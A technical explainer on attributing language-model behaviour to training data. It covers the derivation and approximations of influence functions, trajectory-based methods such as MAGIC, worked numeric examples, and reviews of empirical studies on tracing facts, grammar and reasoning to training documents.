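2. Now count *z* a little more or less, by minimising *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. Setting ε = −1/*n* cancels the example's own term in the average, which removes it.
3. The lowest point moves by some amount Δ. The gradient is zero there too: ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
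4. If ε is small, so is Δ. The gradient of *R* started at zero and changes at the rate *H*, so it is now about *H*Δ. The other term is about ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). Hence *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0.
5. Solving for Δ and setting ε = −1/*n* gives the change in the weights, Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
6. Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this into a change in the query's loss:

estimated effect = (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

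The gradient of *z* gives the direction in which the example pulled the weights. Applying *H*⁻¹, in effect dividing by the curvature, accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. If moving the weights in some direction would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, removing *z* will not move them far in that direction. The query's gradient then converts the movement into a change in loss.

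### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number θ. The loss on each example *z* is half the squared difference between θ and *z*, ½(θ − *z*)². The best fit is the average, 3.

To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we need its gradient, θ − *z* = 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian, which is 1. The formula predicts that the fit will change by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The actual new fit is the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

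For a query at 2, the loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5 before the removal and ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125 afterwards. The query's gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the formula predicts a change of 1 × (−1) = −1 and a new loss of −0.5, which is impossible because half a square cannot be negative.

Two approximations cause this. The formula keeps the curvature of all three examples, although only two remain after the removal. It also follows a straight line down from the current loss, while the real loss curve flattens out and turns up again. Both matter less when one example is a small part of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, removing a single 6 barely moves the fit:

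| | 3 numbers | 3,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fit before removal | 3 | 3 |
| True fit after removal | 1.5 | 2.9989997 |
| Estimated fit | 2 | 2.9990000 |
| True loss on the query | 0.125 | 0.4990002 |
| Estimated loss | −0.5 | 0.4990000 |

For an average of *n* numbers, the estimated shift is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true shift, so it is a third too small with three numbers and 0.03 per cent too small with 3,000.

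A method called a Newton step divides by the curvature of only the remaining examples, which replaces −3/3 with −3/2 and gives the right answer, 1.5. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here, and that influence functions often get the pattern of changes right but considerably underestimate their size. For a simple classifier with random bell-curve inputs, they proved that the gap between the two methods shrinks roughly with the square of the number of examples, so doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter. The gap grows with the number of weights and the number of examples removed.

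Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof assumes that the number of weights is far below the square root of the number of examples. Large language models are far from meeting this condition. Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, while the square root of its 5.5 trillion training tokens is about 2.3 million. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar patterns to hold more widely, but for such models the evidence has to come from retraining experiments.

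Koh and Liang checked estimates of influence on small models by retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they retrained without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 (where 1 is perfect) over the 100 most influential images.

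Koh and Liang also showed how an auditor could use the scores. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deleted most of the children who had not returned, which left four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test data. When Koh and Liang calculated influence on one of these errors, the four children scored 30 to 40 times higher than any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

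### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 32 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using a program that can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers with about as much computation as a gradient takes. By repeating this multiplication, the program can find *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*q*, θ̂) for a query. It then takes the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Even this is too slow for large language models, so researchers replace the Hessian with something simpler.

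Gradient similarity, the option that needs the least computation, drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. This can rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose a model has two weights, the curvature of the loss is 100 times greater along the first than along the second (*H* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal), and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (10, 1) and example B has (0, 5). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 5. With the Hessian, A's score falls to 10/100 + 1 = 1.1, because A's gradient is mostly along the first weight, which A can shift only slightly before the loss on the other examples rises sharply. B's score is still 5.

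K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps a compressed version of the Hessian and treats each layer of the network separately. A layer's gradient at each token is the product of two shorter lists, one for the layer's inputs and one for the loss's sensitivity to its outputs, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a software library for these calculations. K-FAC uses this structure by averaging the curvature information for the inputs and outputs separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC instead stores two tables of a million entries each and inverts them separately.

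A refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC makes another pass through the training data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on language models in *Under the Influence*. They describe K-FAC and EK-FAC as the most faithful of these approximations in theory. In their experience, the EK-FAC correction did not clearly improve the results, and they used plain K-FAC.

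Random projection shortens the gradients. Each number in the shortened gradient is a random weighted sum of the original entries, and dot products between shortened gradients stay close, on average, to those between the originals. TRAK, the best-known method of this kind, also treats the network as a much simpler classifier working on the shortened gradients, which makes the influence formula easy to compute. A typical setting in Liu and colleagues' library reduces a layer's gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers.

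Liu and colleagues used these techniques to run gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. The runs showed that the model and the calculation fit on this hardware, but each run scored only 512 training sequences. Scoring a whole training set would take far longer.

### Following the training run

The influence formula uses only the finished model, while other methods use the sequence of updates that produced it. In the simplest kind of training, an update on example *z* changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), where the learning rate η sets the size of each step. This lowers the query's loss by roughly η∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*z*). TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

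TracIn ignores how later updates change an example's contribution. In the three-number example, leaving out one number at a single update shifts the fit slightly. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later update removes a tenth of the remaining shift, so about 12 per cent is left after 20 updates. In general, each later update multiplies the shift by (1 − η*H*), where η is the learning rate and *H* is the curvature at that update. SOURCE approximates this process without following every update.

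Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it exactly. They give every training example an importance *w*ᵢ, normally 1, and treat the final loss on the query as a function *f* of all these importances. A program works backwards through the training run to find how fast *f* changes with each *w*ᵢ. These rates of change are called metagradients. The predicted loss after removing a set of examples *S* is

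*f*(1, …, 1) − Σ_{*i* in *S*} ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ.

Going backwards through training requires the weights at every stage, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of space. An algorithm called REPLAY saves only a few checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026) describes how it recovers the weights between them by starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeating the updates. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as training the model. Each calculation predicts the effect of removing any set of examples, but only on a single query, so a hundred queries would take roughly as much compute as a hundred training runs.

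To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model trained on examples of following instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

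The method calculates the rates of change exactly, but its prediction still follows a straight line, so in the three-number example it would again predict a loss of −0.5. The method therefore needs smooth training, in which doubling a small change to the data roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though developers can often make them smooth by modifying them.

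Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 updates on a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at every step. Even at 0.4 per cent, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, but a standard 32-bit number format can only hold values up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their rank correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, both statistically indistinguishable from chance.

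The same method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a model with 152 million weights at four stages of learning arithmetic and calculated the influence of only the next 100 updates. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, while those for simple gradient similarity were close to zero on the same tests. For the smaller model, the correlation over one 400-step stretch was −0.08, although the smaller batches of data used there may have contributed. An auditor could therefore check which data mattered while a model was learning a skill, if the developer had saved a checkpoint from around that time.

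### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of methods that follow the training run. They compared the methods' estimates with a narrow version of the leave-one-out effect. To measure this effect, they removed one example from a single update, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and recorded the change in loss.

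Existing formulas for a training example's influence often assume the wrong training algorithm. They describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Developers now train most large models with AdamW, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, which affects later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the SGD formula on models trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimates and the results of retraining, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

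| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
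| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every case. The largest relative improvement was sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still almost useless. Lowering the learning rate made a bigger difference for the two digit networks. Both formulas treat the effect of each update as linear, which is less accurate when the steps are large.

The errors also build up with the number of updates after the example. On the digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested if they were used near the end of training, but it did much worse for early examples. Scores for the last data a model saw are therefore more reliable than scores for the first. This fits the result of Lee and colleagues. It may also help explain why Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.845 for the AdamW formula on GPT-2, slightly above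 MAGIC's 0.833, and in less time. They trained on only 512 sequences in batches of 32, so the whole run lasted 16 updates.

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each score that requires no retraining. On the digit networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this holds for large models, an auditor could use the estimate to decide which scores to ignore. The largest model in their study had about one billion weights.

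### Objections to influence scores

The derivation assumed a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, so the curvature is zero in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. In other directions the curvature may be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and to add a constant λ to its diagonal. Adding λ is called damping.

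Damping can greatly change the scores. Suppose an example's gradient is 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001. Without damping, the estimated change in the weights along that direction is proportional to 1/0.001 = 1,000. Damping with λ = 0.01 reduces this to 1/0.011, or about 91. In a direction with curvature 1, the same damping reduces the estimate by only about 1%.

Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, to save money and avoid overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, although the first step of the derivation requires it to be. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) says that for such a model, the adjusted formula estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to raise or lower its loss on one example, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs. This differs from the leave-one-out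 effect. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) named it the proximal Bregman response function.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, also likens influence functions to briefly training the finished model further, rather than training a new one. When Koh and Liang tested the formula on a neural network, they removed an image and continued training from the existing weights, so their correlation of 0.86 does not measure how well the formula predicts the result of training from scratch. The scores may still be useful to a developer who plans to correct a finished model with some extra training, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would have turned out if it had never seen a particular document.

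Chance causes a different problem. Training begins with random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs.

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes the second, so that the question concerns one particular model. This suits an investigation of why a deployed system gave a certain answer, but the findings may not apply to the next version. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between the scores were at most 0.09. Broader patterns, such as which kinds of training data had the strongest effects, were more consistent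 across runs.

The effects of removing single examples may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the three-number example, removing the 6 changes the fit by −1.5 and removing the 2 changes it by +0.5. These changes add up to −1, which predicts that the fit will fall from 3 to 2. But removing both leaves only the number 1, so the fit is 1. Adding the influence function's estimates predicts a fit of 2.33, which is further off.

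A Newton step for the whole group gives the correct answer of 1, but it has to be recalculated for every group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a compromise that corrects the curvature for each example separately and then adds the results. In this case the total is 2, the same as the sum of the true individual effects. No method that adds fixed scores for individual examples can account for overlap between examples, which also occurs among the many pages that give the moon's diameter.

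Lee and colleagues observed something similar in practice. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of training blocks, and their average score was near zero. When the researchers removed these examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. A developer relying on the average score might therefore have wrongly thought the examples dispensable. The worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

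### Influence without labels

The formula needs a loss for each training example and another for the query. Both are usually calculated using labels. For a language model, the ordinary training error can be used instead. This is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual token. It is averaged over a document's tokens or calculated for the answer to a query.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced a side effect of this choice to individual tokens. The gradient of −ln *p* contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so if the model is 99 per cent sure of the word "Paris" in a training document, that word's contribution shrinks to a hundredth, even though it may be the word that taught the model the fact. Averaging over the document dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues instead used the gradient of −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which lacks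 this factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. The revised method found many more of the documents that had taught a model invented facts. Training did not minimise the new loss, so the derivation no longer strictly applies, but in a separate test, changing the loss brought the scores closer to the results of retraining.

Image models that learn by matching views are harder to handle. They have no correct answer for an image, and their output is a representation. Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, propose a method called Influence-SSL that uses the stability of the representation. They add a little random noise to an image and measure the cosine distance between the representation *t* of the original and the representation *t′* of the altered copy:

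*L* = 1 − (*t* · *t′*)/(‖*t*‖ ‖*t′*‖).

For example, if *t* is (3, 4) and *t′* is (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Harilal and colleagues put this loss into the influence formula for both the training example and the query, using the same image for each. The result, −∇*L*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*, measures an image's influence on the stability of its own representation. They leave the influence of one image on another to future work, so the method does not yet trace a new image back to its sources.

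For a simple linear network, Harilal and colleagues proved that the size of the score is proportional to the squared distance that the representation moves when the image changes slightly. In experiments with three training methods, scores from two runs with different starting weights had correlations above 0.96. These scores are far more consistent than the rankings of Lee and colleagues, but the two measure different things, and a consistent score may not predict the effect of removing the image from the training data. Harilal and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions can differ considerably from the results of retraining in deep networks.

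Low scores identified redundant images. With one training method, the five lowest-scoring car photographs in a standard collection were all copies of the same picture. The scores depend on how the images were altered.

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, do trace a new input back to training examples. Their method, KREPES, replaces the trained network with a simpler stand-in that represents an input by its similarity to a set of training examples, called landmarks. If *k*(*x*ₗ, *x*) is the similarity between landmark *x*ₗ and input *x*, the representation is

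*f*(*x*) = Σₗ *k*(*x*ₗ, *x*) *A*ₗ,

where each *A*ₗ is a list of coefficients. The similarities come from the network's gradients, since two inputs count as similar if they would pull its weights in similar directions.

The coefficients start at values that reflect only these similarities. KREPES then calculates one large step that reduces the self-supervised loss, again using the Gauss–Newton matrix with damping, and records the change Δ*A*ₗ for each landmark. A landmark's influence on the input is *k*(*x*ₗ, *x*) × ‖Δ*A*ₗ‖. For example, a landmark with similarity 0.8 and a change of length 0.5 scores 0.4, while one with similarity 0.3 and a change of length 1 scores 0.3. The score describes how far the training objective moved the input's representation through that landmark. It does not estimate the leave-one-out effect, because the calculation does not remove or reweight any examples.

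Zarvandi and colleagues used the scores to audit a model trained on Adult-1M, a dataset about people and their incomes. They checked how closely each person matched their most influential landmarks on a feature such as age, and compared this with the match to random landmarks. If ages in the data span 50 years, a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old landmark have an agreement of 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Higher agreement with the influential landmarks than with random ones means the representation preserves the feature. They found that the model used demographic features as a proxy for income, although it was trained without income labels.

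## What influence scores find in language model training data

Grosse and colleagues brought influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC to rank training passages for models with up to about 50 billion weights, then read the top-ranked passages. According to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), Grosse and colleagues found that the larger the model, the more abstract the connection between its answer and the influential passages. Sindlinger and colleagues point to a less encouraging observation in the 2023 paper, that the scores seemed to follow surface features of the text more than its meaning.

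A top-ranked passage might state the answer, show how to work it out, or just share a few words with it. An auditor needs to know which of these to expect, and later studies have tried to measure how often each happens.

### Supporting text and influential text

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of English web text, about 160 billion tokens. They then ranked every passage by influence score for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

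TrackStar is a version of the influence formula. For each passage, a program calculates the gradient and divides every entry by its typical size during training, so that a few large entries do not dominate. It shortens the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection and adjusts for curvature, giving less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as those that reflect the wording of the question template. Finally, it scales each gradient to length 1, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest. The shortened gradients took up 87 terabytes.

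Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 uses no information about the model. In one test, software judged whether any of the top ten passages supported the fact. In the other, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately, then averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

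| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without scaling or the curvature adjustment | 1.5% | 0.04% |

Keyword search was better at finding text that states a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding text that raises the probability the model gives that fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar chose. The one-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of extra training on a finished model, which can differ from the leave-one-out effect.

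Many of the influential passages seem to have supported a guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model lacks information about the person and relies on associations between names and countries. For a question about a Dutch man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Overall, 62 per cent of the top passages contained at least part of the correct answer. Some were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

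The same method can help explain mistakes. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5 per cent of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported its answer. Many of these supported answers were correct alternatives to the answer key. For example, the key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor, and he is both.

TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and as training went on. But good results on a small test may not carry over to a full training set. TRAK scored 0.401 at picking out the supporting sentences from about 300 distractors, on a scale where 1 means that a supporting sentence always came first. Its score fell to 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

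### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues asked whether models solve problems by retrieving worked answers from their training data. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and used EK-FAC to score 5 million sampled training documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. A typical problem was (7 − 4) × 7, which the model solved by computing 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21.

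For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the researchers counted an answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents, but they found only two complete answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the sample found documents outside the top 500 that contained steps of the answer.

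The influential documents for mathematics more often showed a method. For 20 questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, documents giving the formula or implementing it in code were among the 100 most influential for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers, whereas the scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this correlation, so shared wording cannot explain all of it.

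Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the surprisal (−ln *p*) of the model's whole answer. By this measure, individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

The researchers acknowledge that their results allow the opposite conclusion. The models might have relied on a few rare documents missing from the sample, in which case the top-ranked documents were only the best of a relatively uninfluential set. They think this unlikely because the top documents were so clearly relevant and because answers that were in the sample scored low. This reasoning is convincing for the subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, but it may not hold for less common kinds of reasoning. They also did not retrain the large models without the influential documents, so the result depends on the accuracy of the scores.

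### A test with known answers

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew beforehand which training data had taught the model something. They published it in November 2026. It has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another on only the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
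3. Calculate influence scores for those questions, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the property.

The second step confirms that the separated sentences made the difference. Chang and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues had not taken this step with their models' original training data. Each test question contains a correct sentence and one or more incorrect ones, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the highest probability. In the main analysis, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

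They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for the openly licensed text and 3,221 for Wikipedia. The table gives results for the largest models, and its last column shows the best result among gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

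| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" (*There are few cars*) | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negative (*I'm not playing anymore*) | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions (*Which girls ran?*) | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives (*The boy hurt himself*) | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |
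| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar questions and 0.1 per cent or less on the facts. For three of the four constructions, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to roughly chance or below. K-FAC gave the best rankings for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

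BM25 was perfect on reflexives, since every relevant sentence contains a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out "Paris", so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. Its poor result on facts is therefore compatible with its success in the study by Chang and colleagues.

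An auditor usually couldn't use this subtraction, because it requires knowing the right answer and having a matching wrong one. Using only the correct sentence gave fairly similar rankings for facts, quantifiers after "there" and word order, but it was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negative.

### Why removing the sentences did not remove the facts

Accuracy on facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points for the openly licensed text and 3.2 for Wikipedia, although the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. If one of the entities had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they had also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone.

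These small net changes combine larger losses and gains. The full Wikipedia model got 20.5 per cent of 3,221 facts right, or about 660. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, about 40 per cent. Since its total was only about 100 lower, it must also have got right roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. If "Warsaw" rarely appears in the training data, the model is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic and may answer "Prague" instead.

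About 400 facts still survived. Some sentences probably escaped the filter because they referred to an entity in an unexpected way. The model may also have guessed correctly from the remaining text, as Chang and colleagues' model seems to have done with Ethiopian names. A newly trained model may therefore still produce a fact after a developer deletes the sentences known to state it.

The top-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model also suggest that it was guessing. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of them named only one of the two entities in the fact, for example only Paris or only France, and 19 per cent named both. An overlapping 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to length 1 increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

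The method is not necessarily wrong to select a sentence that names only one of a fact's two entities. Such sentences are far more common than those naming both, and together they may teach a model which answers are likely. For rarer entities, removing data that included these sentences caused facts to disappear, although the researchers did not count the sentences as hits. The grammar results included similar near misses, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself" rather than "herself".

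The experiment was small by current standards, with the largest models trained on about a thousandth as many tokens as Olmo 3. The researchers used one architecture and one random seed, and scored samples of about 5 million sentences. They also chose properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences. The method would have more trouble isolating a skill that a model learns from many different kinds of text, and might not work for it at all.

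### Repetition and misleading matches

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the log-odds loss for influence scores, released a benchmark to find out which features of a dataset make tracing difficult. The benchmark let them change one feature at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so that the model could only have learned the answer from the new documents.

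The researchers first varied the number of documents teaching each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right one about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than five of them on average. EK-FAC's success rate fell less, from 70 to 45 per cent, but with both methods widely known facts are harder to trace.

The researchers then added distractors, documents with the same format as the question but about an irrelevant function. TRAK's success rate fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also dropped. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. Names in ordinary text are often less distinctive, so this result probably overstates how well keyword search would do elsewhere.

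Yu and colleagues then tried their two remedies for the dilution of scores across a document. Without them, gradient similarity had a success rate of 1 per cent in a test with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the rate to 30 per cent, using the log-odds loss raised it to 35 per cent, and doing both raised it to 100 per cent.

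Using another group's benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they removed the largest number of documents, factual accuracy fell by 30 per cent with EK-FAC's original scores and by 46 per cent with both the new loss and only the top tokens counted. Counting only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so most of the gain came from the new loss. These experiments all involved fine-tuning, and the main benchmark had one-token answers. An auditor would also have to choose how many tokens to count without knowing the right documents in advance.

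### Disagreement between methods

If two methods both measured a document's influence accurately, they would rank documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents in every case.

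Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text similarity was negligible. Even within the gradient family, rankings from the full influence formula and simple gradient similarity were nearly unrelated on average.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, and only methods in the same family consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75 per cent accuracy. They take this to mean that related methods can partly replace one another. However, they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and such a rule can reverse a ranking. High accuracy therefore shows that two methods draw on related information, but they could still give an auditor different top documents.

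Studies can also disagree about which method is better. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the one-step test on a small model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia. Training on BM25's top ten passages changed the probability of the model's output by 57.0 per cent. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9 per cent, about the same as random passages (8.8 per cent). Chang and colleagues had found TrackStar well ahead of BM25. Unlike Chang and colleagues, Berdoz and colleagues traced whole generated sentences, counted changes in either direction, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the queries.

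Schoenegger and Roth warn that when methods disagree, someone could choose the one that supports a claim they already want to make. An auditor can guard against this by naming the method before seeing its results and by checking whether a method from another family identifies the same data.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting influential examples

Retraining a model without the top-ranked passages tests a ranking more directly than comparing it with another ranking. Berdoz and colleagues did this with a model trained on 2 million tokens of literature. Their method takes two copies of the trained model, trains one slightly towards an output the model generated and the other slightly away from it, and looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. In a test on only four generated sentences, removing up to 100 of these passages and retraining raised the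 loss on the output more than removing the top choices of BM25, TrackStar or a text-similarity method.

Broader behaviour has proved harder to change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples estimated to encourage this behaviour most, and the 2.5 per cent estimated to discourage it most. They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight in training, or rewriting their answers while keeping the questions.

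Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or reweighting training examples, but these changes had weak and inconsistent effects. They did not reliably change the behaviour more than the same changes to random examples did, and sometimes moved it the wrong way. Trying other weights did not help. However, rewriting the answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to respond made the models decline less often. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

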